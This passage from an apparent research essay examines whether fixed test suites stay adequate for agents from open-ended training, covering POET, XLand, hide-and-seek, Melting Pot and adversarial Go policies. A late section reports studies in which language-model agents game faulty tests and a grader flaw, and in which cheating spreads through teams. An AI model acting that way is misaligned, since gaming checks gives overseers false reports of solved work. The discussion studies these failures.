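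XLand's fixed test set kept showing progress as the training tasks changed. The best agent earned some reward on 91% of the test tasks after two generations and 95% after five. Its normalised score rose from 23% to 82% at the 10th percentile of games and from 79% to 112% at the median. Scores can exceed 100% because of how Stooke and colleagues calculated them.

### Scoring against the best agents so far

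Raw rewards in XLand aren't comparable between tasks, because an agent may be able to collect reward almost continuously in one task but only for a few moments in another. An average would give most weight to the tasks that offer the most reward. Dividing each score by the best possible score would solve this, but nobody knows the best possible policy for most of these games.

Stooke and colleagues divide by the best result they can get from known agents instead. For a game g and an agent π, the normalised score is

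perf(π, g) / max perf(π′, g)

where perf is the average reward against whichever known co-players make things hardest, and the maximum is over all mixtures π′ of known agents. A mixture picks one of several agents at random, with fixed probabilities. Game theorists call the best such mixture a Nash equilibrium strategy.

If an agent earns 300 on a game and the best mixture earns 400, the agent scores 0.75. If the next generation of agents raises the best result to 600, the first agent's score falls to 0.5, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Stooke and colleagues then compute every percentile from 0 to 50 of an agent's scores across games. They call one agent better than another only if it does at least as well at every one of these percentiles and better at one or more. Because the comparison stops at the median, an agent can't make up for failing most games by excelling at a few.

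They gave up a fixed numerical measure partly because they didn't know the optimal scores, and partly because of theoretical work on multiplayer games. According to that work, finding better agents and improving the evaluation are the same problem, since a new agent is also a new opponent that may expose weaknesses in the others.

However, they used the moving yardstick only on the validation set, to steer training. For the reported results, they kept the test tasks, co-players and reference agents fixed. The median of 112% means that on at least half the games, the final agent did at least 12% better than the best mixture of reference agents. The reference scores had become too low to represent the best achievable play, but the tasks could still separate a stronger agent from a weaker one, so a suite can need new reference scores before it needs new tasks.

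### How POET invents its courses

POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, dates from 2019. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, revised the algorithm and gave it a much richer supply of terrain. Its agents are simulated two-legged walkers that have to cross a two-dimensional landscape from left to right. POET pairs each course with one walker, starting with flat ground and an untrained walker, and then repeats four operations:

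1. Every 150 rounds of training, it makes slightly altered copies of the courses whose walkers are doing well enough.
2. It discards copies that are too easy or too hard for the existing walkers, and adds the most novel of the rest. Once 40 courses are active, each addition moves the oldest course into an archive.
3. It keeps training each walker on its own course, by trying random changes to the walker's neural network and moving towards the changes that improve its score.
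4. Every 25 rounds, it tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor beats the resident walker's best recent score, both immediately and after one step of training there, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

The original POET measured novelty using features its designers had picked, such as stump height and gap width, so it couldn't detect a course that was new in some other way. Enhanced POET instead compares courses by how the walkers rank on them. It runs every active and archived walker on the course, caps very high and very low scores, and converts the scores to ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. A course's novelty is the average distance between its list of ranks and those of the five most similar courses.

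For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it steps easily over high stumps and comes first on a course full of them. With five walkers, and the other four keeping their order, the distance between the two courses is

√(4 × 0.25² + 1²) ≈ 1.12

Completely reversing the order would give a distance of 1.58. A rougher course that slowed every agent but left their order unchanged would have a distance of 0, however different it looked.

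The complete evaluation sets of coevolution theory rest on the same idea, that a test is worth having if it distinguishes among agents in a new way. This idea also suggests why a suite of early courses would become less useful. POET favours courses that rank the walkers differently from any similar course it already has, so rankings on early courses predict rankings on later ones poorly.

But a new ranking doesn't always require a new ability. Suppose walker A can cross wide gaps but only low stumps, walker B is fairly good at both, and walker C can cross high stumps but only narrow gaps. A gap course ranks them A, B, C, and a stump course ranks them C, B, A. A course with moderate gaps and moderate stumps might put B first, which neither of the others does. POET could count that course as novel, even though a suite with one gap course and one stump course would already have tested both abilities.

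### How long the invention lasted

To measure progress, Wang and colleagues count the novel environments that POET has created and solved. A course counts if it was neither too hard nor too easy when judged against every walker the run had produced so far, and if some walker eventually solved it. They reason that a system would no longer be producing meaningful challenges if its existing agents could already solve all its future courses. The count is much better evidence for premise 4 than a count of tasks, because a thousand trivial variations on a course wouldn't raise it.

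The original POET described each course with a few numbers for the roughness of the ground and the ranges of stump heights and gap widths. The count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In Enhanced POET, a small neural network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations can add nodes and connections to this network, so the terrain can become more intricate without a preset limit. The count kept rising through all 60,000 iterations, though slightly more slowly after 30,000, as harder courses took longer to solve.

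Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the richer encoding. The comparison also changed the algorithm, but their other experiments make this explanation plausible. With the old encoding, the new novelty measure produced courses as diverse and difficult as the old one did, but used 82% more computation. The new transfer rule also matched the old results, with 20% less computation. So neither change seems to have widened the range of courses by itself.

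The original POET already produced courses beyond the range of a standard benchmark, Bipedal Walker Hardcore from OpenAI's Gym. The Gym environment has stumps up to 2.0 units high, gaps up to 3.0 wide and a roughness of 1.0. The courses that Wang and colleagues call extremely challenging reach at least 2.4, 6.0 and 4.5 on the same measures. A suite sampled from the Gym environment would contain no gap wider than 3.0, so its results would be only indirect evidence of whether a walker could cross a gap of 6.0.

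### Whether the later courses required something new

Wang and colleagues tested whether later courses were hard to learn or only looked complicated. From each of five runs, they took the course with the lowest initial score in each of the early, middle and late periods, for 15 targets in all. They then tried to train walkers on these targets without POET. Some walkers trained directly on the target, while others followed a hand-made curriculum that began on flat ground and raised the terrain to its full height in steps of 2%. Each approach used two learning algorithms, with five attempts per target and as much simulated experience as POET had used on the target and its ancestors.

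Both approaches could solve early targets, but they did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones (p < 0.01). One solved some middle targets, and neither solved the late ones. The comparison somewhat favors POET, because Wang and colleagues selected the targets from courses that POET had already solved. A second POET run might not have solved them either. Still, the result shows that the late courses weren't just more elaborate versions of the early ones. Someone writing a suite in advance who thought of a late course would have had no walker that could solve it, and direct training would have suggested that it was impossible.

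The walkers were also specialists. Wang and colleagues tested the walkers from the first 80 courses of one run on all 80 courses. Walkers predictably did poorly on courses created much later than their own, but they also had limited success on earlier ones. No walker could solve most of the courses. Many late walkers would therefore score poorly on a suite built from early courses, even though they could cross ground that earlier walkers could not.

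This is good evidence that success on one course can be almost useless for predicting success on another. It is weaker evidence about the abilities of a single general agent, because POET trains each walker on one course at a time and never rewards it for remembering the others. AdA trained one much larger network across a wide range of tasks, and the network did well on many tasks it had never seen. The specialisation of POET's walkers may have more to do with how they are trained than with the courses.

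### Does "open-ended" already mean "less covered"?

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness in a way that almost guarantees, without any experiment, that early tests lose their value. Their definition requires that what the process produces becomes harder to predict for an observer who stops learning. Suppose the process produces a series of agents, and the observer is a tester who uses results up to time t to predict which tasks a later agent can do. The definition then implies that old results become a worse guide to new agents.

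However, the tester still runs each new agent on the same 500 tasks, and so gets new results about that agent. The definition doesn't rule out that these results are enough to predict everything else the agent can do.

It also doesn't say how much worse the old results become. Suppose the share of wrong predictions is

ℓ(t, T) = 0.1 · (1 − 2^−(T−t))

This keeps rising as T moves further from t, so the process is novel, and it falls whenever t moves closer to T, so the process is also learnable. But it never reaches 0.1, so a tester could stop looking at the agents on the first day and still always be right more than nine times out of ten, even though the process meets the definition exactly.

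The answer also depends on who is observing. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle that knows the perfect strategy for Go and tracks the win rate of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, against that strategy. No new version of AlphaZero is novel to this oracle, even if human players find it surprising. Similarly, a tester whose suite measured every relevant ability would not need a new test, even if the agent improved in ways that surprised everyone else.

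Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that novelty and learnability "give no guarantee of coverage". Coverage here means how thoroughly the process explores a problem, not how thoroughly a suite tests an agent. They give the example of AlphaZero reimplementations, which lose to strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. Such a gap could remain after years of increasingly sophisticated self-play, so a suite made only from situations that arose in training could miss it too.

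The coverage claim therefore needs an additional assumption, that what is new about later agents doesn't show up in their results on old tests.

### Environments written as code or rendered by a model

Newer generators don't depend on a fixed set of terrain parameters. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose a task in words, based on tasks that earlier agents have learned or failed to learn. A language model then writes the environment as a Python program, including the physics of any moving parts and the reward. A check compares the result with the most similar tasks in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different. If an agent fails to learn the task, the language model can revise the program and try again.

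In one run with training, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6. One new task required a robot to cross a bridge with both gaps and moving segments, after earlier agents had learned to cross one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The combination was new, but the task may have required little new skill. The robot had only six possible actions, such as turning, jumping or going forward.

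Faldor and colleagues also consider POET's count of solved environments incomplete, because it includes new environments whether or not they are interesting. They counted only those that a language model also judged interesting, and this stricter count kept rising for as long as they had the resources to run the system.

Faldor and colleagues did not test their agents on a common suite. Each agent specialised in one task, and a success check written by a language model determined whether it had learned that task. In a study with 50 people, these verdicts matched human judgement 72.7% of the time. Faldor and colleagues say they offer no evidence of generalisation across tasks. Their results show that a program can keep producing learnable tasks that a language model rates as interesting, but not whether a few of those tasks would have been enough to test an agent that had learned them all.

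World models also replace the simulator. Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, generates a 3D scene from a text description or a starting image and responds to keyboard and mouse controls in real time. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built on the Gemini language model that follows instructions in such worlds and in commercial video games. The agent can also practise in a new environment, where one model sets tasks and another scores its attempts.

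The SIMA Team measured the agent's performance in two games it hadn't trained on: ASKA, a survival game about Vikings, and Minecraft, where they used 50 tasks from an existing benchmark with 15 starting configurations each. They assessed its behaviour in Genie 3's worlds only qualitatively. The quantitative results therefore come from games with a limited set of rules, while the evidence from the most open-ended environments consists of examples. ASKA and Minecraft do test general skills, such as gathering resources and using tools, but nobody can calculate what share of Genie's possible worlds they represent, because there is no list of those worlds' features to sample from.

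The generator has also changed since then. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor with built-in sound, more advanced physics and natural human motion. A suite of silent scenes can't test whether an agent uses sound, much as the hypothetical suite drawn in still air couldn't test how an agent copes with wind.

### When a generator runs out

A defender of fixed suites can reply that every generator built so far has limits, so the loss of coverage must eventually stop. The original POET ran out of new kinds of course after a third of the iterations that Enhanced POET completed. Wang and colleagues think Enhanced POET will inevitably run out of new, crossable courses too, because its neural networks can in theory describe any landscape, but a two-legged walker can physically cross only some of them. OMNI-EPIC is also limited, because the programs it writes all run in one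 physics simulator.

The reply is right about any one generator with a fixed encoding. A tester who waits until the count of novel environments levels off can draw a suite from everything the generator has produced, and that suite won't go out of date while the generator and the training method stay the same. A suite drawn earlier will still lack the environments that came later. For example, a suite from the first 5,000 iterations of the original POET would lack the courses created between then and iteration 20,000, even though POET produced little that was new after iteration 20,000.

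A count that stops rising can also mean that the agents have stopped learning, rather than that the space has no new environments left. Wang and colleagues count only courses that a walker eventually solves, so a better learning algorithm or a larger network might make the count rise again on the same terrain. Enlarging the agent and enlarging the task pool each improved AdA's results on held-out tasks, so limits in both may have caused its plateau.

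In practice, designers also tend to replace a generator before or soon after it runs out of new environments. They replaced POET's terrain parameters with neural networks, added rules to XLand that create and destroy objects, and added sound to Genie. A suite drawn from a generator just before it is replaced covers that generator most completely, but none of its tests contain the features that the next generator adds.

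## What happens when agents set tasks for one another?

The designers of POET and XLand had to rewrite their generators to get new kinds of task. According to premise 3, agents that learn together can create new tasks for one another without a rewrite. If so, a suite can cover less over time even if the world, the goals and the rules haven't changed since testers wrote it.

### When a sequence of challenges goes in circles

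Leibo and colleagues proposed autocurricula as a way around what they call the "problem problem". Research on general agents needs more and more environments, which are laborious to build, much like video games. In an autocurriculum, the agents supply the challenges. A challenge is a change in how well a policy does compared with the alternatives. For example, a football team that always attacks down the left faces a challenge once its opponents learn to defend the left, even if its own play hasn't changed. An innovation is a new and reliable problem-solving ability, which is close to a competency.

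Premise 4 depends on innovations, which challenges don't always produce. Suppose agents play rock-paper-scissors, and each generation trains only to beat the one before. Rock gives way to paper, paper to scissors, and scissors to rock. After 300 generations, each new generation has beaten its predecessor, but the agents have only learned the same three behaviours a hundred times.

A very small suite is enough here. Let a player throw rock, paper and scissors with fixed probabilities r, p and s, and count a win as +1 and a loss as −1. Its average scores are then

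- p − s against an opponent who always throws rock,
- s − r against one who always throws paper,
- r − p against one who always throws scissors.

Since r + p + s = 1, any two of these scores determine all three probabilities. Two fixed opponents are therefore enough to test any such player fully, and no later generation will make a third necessary. But the tester has to look at the scores separately, because the three always add up to zero and their average would be the same for every player.

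Leibo and colleagues describe this kind of autocurriculum as one that "endlessly chases its own tail". Self-play can cycle in the same way if the agent forgets how to beat its older versions. The usual remedy is to keep a large and varied set of old versions as opponents. Leibo and colleagues think self-play in Go and chess still keeps producing innovations, though some don't last. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard sequences from human play and later dropped some for new variations. A test for one of the dropped sequences would have shown a decline while the program was getting stronger.

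Agents can also cycle through the same strategies while their skills grow. Leibo and colleagues distinguish an agent's strategic choice, such as whether to attack, from the sequence of basic actions that carries it out, and these actions may differ each time the agent returns to the same choice. In a physical game, for example, an agent might return to an old plan with a new way of climbing. In rock-paper-scissors, carrying out a choice takes no skill, so repeating the cycle adds nothing new.

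Leibo and colleagues doubt that autocurricula alone would supply enough variety. They point out that the same mechanism should apply to other animals, which have not accumulated innovations as humans have. They suggest humans escape the circles because their cultural memory is unusually long.

### Six phases of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI studied an autocurriculum in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share an area with randomly generated rooms and walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. An agent can move, grab objects, or lock them in place so that only its own team can unlock them.

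A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody earns a reward. At each step after that, the hiders get +1 if the seekers can't see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. Agents also lose 10 for straying too far outside the play area. They get no direct reward for moving a box or a ramp.

| Phase | What the agents learned | Episodes of training so far |
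|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3. Ramp use | Seekers move a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | About 380 million |
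| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock every box before building the fort | Later still |

These counts are approximate. Elsewhere the paper puts ramp defence at 132.3 million episodes.

Baker and colleagues expected ramp defence to be the last phase, because it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. Box surfing is possible because an agent can move itself without touching the ground, and a box it is holding moves with it. The hiders discovered that they could defend against this by locking all the boxes, but their reward would have been a poor guide to that change. It kept falling, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box.

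The number of phases depended on the variety of the worlds. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls but kept everything else random, only four phases appeared. With one agent on each side and no walls, there were two. So premise 3 partly relies on premise 1, because the agents could invent more tasks for each other when the generator had more features to combine.

### A suite written after ramp defence

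If the team had stopped at about 110 million episodes, it could have written a suite by hand around the four strategies it knew, with tests such as entering a fort by ramp. That suite would not have tested riding boxes or locking up spare ones.

A suite made from the agents themselves would have done better. The team could have frozen the best hiders and seekers of that moment and used them as co-players to test all later agents. The frozen hiders lock away the ramps and sit in a fort, but seekers that had learned to surf would still get in, and their higher scores would reveal an ability nobody had imagined. However, the frozen seekers can't surf, so a hider that locks every box would do no better against them than one that doesn't, and the suite would miss surf defence. In general, old opponents can reveal a new attack that works on them, but not a defence against an attack they never learned.

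It is less clear how many new competencies the last two phases involved. Hiders had been locking boxes since phase 2 and ramps since phase 4, so surf defence may be an old skill put to new use. Box surfing is more likely to be a new one, though it relies on a quirk of the simulation, and Baker and colleagues list it among the unwanted behaviours they want future environments to prevent.

In a variant of the game, hiders had to protect food from seekers. During the preparation phase, they pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The team had expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. The new strategy used the familiar skills of pushing and placing objects, so people can fail to predict what agents will do even when it requires few new abilities.

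### Five tests for agents that had learned to hide

Baker and colleagues found the six phases by watching the agents and tracking how objects moved. They argue that this method will become intractable as environments grow and autocurricula become more open-ended. Researchers can't tell from reward whether both teams are improving or both have stagnated, or from a rating based on wins whether an agent has learned a new skill or improved an old one. Baker and colleagues therefore proposed a fixed suite of five tests.

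For each test, the team reset the last layer of the agent's network and then trained the agent, so the tests are not zero-shot. In Object Counting, they froze the rest of the network and trained only a new output layer to read an answer from the agent's memory. They compared agents from hide-and-seek with agents that had no previous training and with agents previously trained by count-based exploration, which rewards agents for reaching situations they have rarely seen.

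| Test | What the agent has to do | Hide-and-seek agents against the others | Change over the six phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes move left or right behind a wall, and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than count-based exploration | Very good in phase 1, much worse later |
| Lock and Return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better | Rose with every phase, by 20% in all |
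| Sequential Lock | Work out the hidden order in which four boxes will lock, using ramps to get in and out of rooms without doors | Slightly better | Improved |
| Construction From Blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better | Little relation to phase |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as untrained agents, but slower to learn | Little relation to phase |

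The hide-and-seek agents did better on three of the five tests, by small margins and mostly over only three training runs. Scores on the memory and navigation tests tracked the agents' progress, but scores on the two manipulation tests did not, even though the phases differed most obviously in how the agents handled objects. Phase 1 agents, which had never used a tool, did about as well on the manipulation tests as agents from later phases. The hide-and-seek agents had no advantage on Shelter Construction, although hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes.

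Baker and colleagues believe the agents' skills were entangled, meaning the network had not stored them in a form it could easily separate and reuse. They conjecture that hide-and-seek helped on the three tests where an agent could reuse its way of representing the scene, but not on the tests where it had to reuse a skill.

If this is right, the results give premise 4 only qualified support. The suite missed the change in how agents used objects, even though the people who wrote it had seen all six phases. But if the agents could build shelters only in hide-and-seek, their ability was much narrower than the word "building" suggests, and a test of general building skill gave the right result when it showed no improvement. Resetting the last layer makes it harder to decide between these readings, because the reset removed part of what turned the agents' learning into actions.

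On Object Counting, the agents lost an ability they had in phase 1. A later agent may lack skills an earlier one had, so adding up every invention from a training run overstates what a suite has to cover for the final agent.

Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that this game allows a limited range of strategies, probably none beyond the six phases. A tester who waited for the sixth phase could write a suite covering them all, as a tester could once the original POET had levelled off.

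### The same game with different company

Changing an agent's co-players can also change what its score means, even if the agent learns nothing further. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a suite to measure this, with a design summarised as "Substrate + Background Population = Scenario". The substrate is the physical world and its rules, and agents may train in it without limit. The background population is a set of trained co-players that the agents meet only in the test. The first version had about 85 scenarios on 21 substrates. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) follows the same principle and typically mixes unfamiliar co-players with familiar ones.

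Some agents did well in training but badly in the test, where they met unfamiliar co-players. One substrate is based on the stag hunt, in which cooperating can bring a higher reward but is risky for a player whose partner may not cooperate. Two kinds of agent trained to maximise the group's average reward matched their self-interested counterparts in training on this substrate, but scored closer to random play in the test. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. But self-interested training is not always better. In Clean Up, where players have to take time away from harvesting berries to clean a river, only agents trained for the group's benefit did significantly better than random.

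Another kind of test fills every position with copies of one agent. In a game about running chemical reactions, one type of agent did well in training and in the other tests but poorly in this one. Some of its members had specialised and relied on others to do the rest of the work. A suite that tested only the original team would not have revealed this.

Even rock-paper-scissors becomes harder to cover in Melting Pot. Players walk around collecting rocks, papers or scissors, and what they have collected determines how they fare when they meet. A player can watch what its opponent is gathering and switch, or pretend to gather one thing before gathering another. Testing a player against two opponents that each always make the same choice would no longer reveal everything about it, because those tests wouldn't show how the player reacts to a feint.

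A suite that varies worlds but uses only a few co-players, such as XLand's, which used seven, may miss a good deal. Varying worlds and co-players separately may not be enough, since an opponent who is harmless in an open room could be dangerous in a narrow corridor. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a training method for two-player games that chooses the environment and the co-player together.

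### Losing to an opponent that amateurs can beat

Go seems well suited to a fixed suite. The rules don't change, all play happens on a board, and programs such as KataGo have been far better than any human for years. A natural test of such a program would be to play it against the strongest opponents available.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, using less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then capturing the ring, which KataGo fails to predict. The strategy also works against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts can learn to play it.

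The opponent that beats KataGo loses to amateurs, and KataGo beats amateurs, so the three form a circle like rock, paper and scissors. Before this result, some researchers had argued that such circles become rarer as players of games like Go improve. If that were reliable, a suite of strong opponents would be enough to test a strong program. But a tester choosing opponents by strength would have left out the one that exposes KataGo's weakness.

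The discussion so far has been about abilities that an agent has but a suite misses. In this case KataGo lacked an ability, which a suite can miss for the same reason. If no test depends on judging rings of stones correctly, the suite can't distinguish a program that can do it from one that can't.

The obvious response is to add the attack to the suite and train the weakness away. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

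- KataGo's developers had started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. After further training against the new program, however, the attacker's win rate went from 0% back up to 92%.
- The team alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program could beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, but the last attacker still won 42% of games even when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. A newly trained attacker won 81% when the program searched 512 positions per move, though only 4% at 4,096.
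- They built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the usual kind was to blame. It lost 78% of games to an adapted version of the attack.

Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack. The first defence would therefore have scored perfectly on a suite containing the original attack, but a variant of that attack soon won most of its games.

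A tester can sort tasks into clusters and test a few from each, but this works only if the clusters match how the agent generalises. In these experiments, most of the reliable attacks were versions of the same trick, differing in the size of the ring or the stones inside it. A person who has learned to handle one version can handle the others, so by human standards they form a single cluster that one test should cover. But programs that learned to handle one version did not reliably handle the next. The tester may find out which clusters fit the agent only by trying more variants. Clusters drawn by human standards could still work for an agent that had learned the general idea, as human players have.

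Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that only plays opponents that evaluate positions as it does may learn a flawed way of judging positions that none of them exploits. Similarly, the cooperators in Melting Pot had never encountered a defector.

### Language models that read a teammate's work

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that a language-model agent's behaviour can depend on the other agents around it in a similar way. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty visible test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests and told agents to report a task that they couldn't complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

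Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of this gap could come from the problems themselves, since agents saw a cheat only on problems where a teammate had already cheated. Another experiment avoided this difficulty by setting the number of accepted cheats in the record. With no cheats in the record, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 44% of the time, gpt-5.6-terra 17% and gpt-4.1 9%. With one accepted cheat there, the rates were 96%, 58% and 86% respectively.

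The first of those starting rates is high because one sentence in the team instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 agents to cheat without seeing any teammate's work. A tester's estimate of how often a model cheats alone can therefore depend heavily on one sentence in the instructions.

Cheating also spread without any label of approval. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

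The models' weights stayed fixed, so unlike the hiders and seekers, these agents weren't acquiring abilities through training. The evidence that the habit persisted is mixed. Within one conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents who started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

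The solo test's main omission was a condition under which the agents would use an ability they already had. A tester who knows this can fix the problem with little extra work by running the same tasks with an accepted cheat in view. The size of the error varies between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so a solo test would have given the right impression of it.

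Vaid's experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and most began with a planted cheat. Google DeepMind observed a similar spread that began with an agent's own discovery, in a case quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2026). A hundred agents were working together on 71 open mathematical problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved, which gave them a perfect score.

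## Under what conditions would a small suite be enough?

A small suite is enough if the tests it leaves out would add no new information. Two formal results give exact conditions for this. In software testing, a modest suite can find every failure if each failure depends on at most a few features. In coevolution theory, a limited set of tests can make every distinction among a given group of agents, no matter how many other tests exist.

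### Covering every combination of a few features

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a microwave oven controller that fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is set to 20 minutes. Any test with those two settings exposes the failure, whatever the other settings are. A tester who is sure that no failure depends on more than t settings can therefore skip most of the possible tests and run only a covering array, a set of tests in which every combination of values of any t settings appears at least once.

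Covering arrays can be small because each test contains many combinations. For example, ten on/off switches have 960 possible settings of three switches at a time, and Kuhn (2012) shows an array that covers them all in 13 tests. Each test sets all ten switches, so it includes 120 of the 960.

In general, n factors with v values each have C(n, t) · vᵗ combinations of t values. A single test contains C(n, t) of them, so no array can have fewer than vᵗ tests. An upper estimate comes from drawing N tests at random. Each combination is missing from all N with probability (1 − v⁻ᵗ)ᴺ, so the expected number of missing combinations is

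C(n, t) · vᵗ · (1 − v⁻ᵗ)ᴺ

Once N is large enough to bring this below 1, at least one set of N tests must include everything. This happens at about

N = vᵗ · ln(C(n, t) · vᵗ)

The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, because ln C(n, t) grows roughly as t · ln n. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which distributes software for building these arrays, also gives their size as proportional to vᵗ log n. NIST has produced test sets for more than 2,000 factors but recommends fewer than about ten values per factor.

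Adding two features to the hypothetical ten-feature generator multiplies its task space by 16 but raises the estimate of N for combinations of four features only from about 2,800 to about 3,000. Good algorithms need far fewer tests than random drawing. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that they need up to two or three times the minimum vᵗ, or roughly 500 to 770 tests here. So if failures depend on at most four features, growth in the number of tasks is hardly a problem.

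The hypothetical suite's 500 tests are a random sample, not a covering array, but they still cover small combinations fairly well. The chance that they include a given combination of t features is 1 − (1 − 4⁻ᵗ)⁵⁰⁰, regardless of how many features the generator has.

| Features in the combination | Combinations in the ten-feature generator | Chance that 500 random tests include a given one | Minimum tests to include all |
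|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | Over 99.99% | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 99.96% | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 86% | 256 |
| 5 | 258,048 | 39% | 1,024 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 11% | 4,096 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 0.05% | 1,048,576 |

The last row is the worst case, where success depends on all ten features at once. For example, if each feature's values are numbered from 0 to 3, an agent might succeed only when the ten numbers add up to an even total. The suite would correctly show that the agent fails about half its tasks. But knowing nine of a task's features doesn't help predict whether the agent will pass it, so a tester who hasn't guessed the rule would have to run every task to find out which ones the agent fails.

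A covering array becomes incomplete if the generator changes. Once the designers add wind and a time limit, a suite that included every combination of four features includes only 69,840 of the new generator's 126,720 combinations, or 55%. The loss comes from keeping the suite fixed rather than from its small size, since a new array would need only slightly more tests than the old one.

### How many factors software failures involve

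Covering arrays would be of little use if failures often depended on ten or twenty factors. Kuhn and colleagues therefore counted the conditions needed to trigger known failures. They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for storing scientific data and compared them with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. In the NASA system, a single value triggered about two thirds of the failures, and one or two values triggered 93%. In the medical devices, testing all pairs would have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. No failure in any of the systems needed more than six conditions.

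NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, updated in June 2025, reports that no failure involving more than six factors has yet been found.

These data come only from failures that somebody found and described well enough to analyse. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls had enough detail. A failure that requires particular values of eight factors, each with four possible values, would occur in one random task out of 65,536, so it could easily exist without reaching a database of error reports. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports several studies in which testing all combinations of four to six factors detected every fault that exhaustive testing did. That is better evidence, because exhaustive testing would also have found failures that depend on more factors, but exhaustive testing is practical only for programs with few possible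 inputs. NIST also says that finding every defect is not guaranteed.

A covering array can miss a failure with only one cause if the array doesn't include the value that triggers it. Kuhn and colleagues mention the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost because its horizontal velocity was higher than that of Ariane 4. An array built from Ariane 4's range of velocities would have missed this failure, however many factors the array combined.

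Some failures also depend on conditions a tester wouldn't think of as inputs. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016), in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type*, found that bugs that are hard to reproduce, which software engineers call "Mandelbugs", tend to involve more factors than ordinary bugs, some of them indirect. Combinatorial testing can find these bugs only if the indirect factors are present during the test. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well when a program's behaviour depends on sequences of events. This is a serious limitation for testing agents, since an episode of hide-and-seek is a sequence of 240 steps in which each player reacts to the others.

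### Does the rule hold for learned behaviour?

The interaction rule may hold because programmers write conditions with few variables. A tutorial by the Austrian research centre SBA Research (2019) compares the failure data with 7,685 conditions from "if" and "while" statements in aircraft software. The number of variables in these conditions is distributed similarly to the number of factors in failures of untested software. If this is why the rule holds, there is less reason to expect it to hold for a neural network, which is not written as a list of conditions and can combine all its inputs in every decision. The rule could still hold for agents for some other reason, such as the way the tasks are built.

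Whether it holds also depends on what the tester counts as a factor. The Go program KataGo, for example, misjudges rings of connected stones. If the factors are the 361 points of the board, each empty, black or white, this failure involves many more than six. If one factor is "the board contains a ring", it may involve only one. The second description is much more useful for testing, but people could write it only after discovering the weakness.

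Continuous quantities and very long lists of possibilities cause a related problem. XLand, for example, has at least 10¹⁵ floor plans, too many to treat as the values of one factor. Testers usually divide such a range into classes and assume that the software behaves the same way throughout each class. That is often reasonable for ordinary software, but whether an agent behaves the same way throughout a class is much of what the tester wants to know. The simulated humanoid handled every posture that had previously made it fall, yet could still fall from others.

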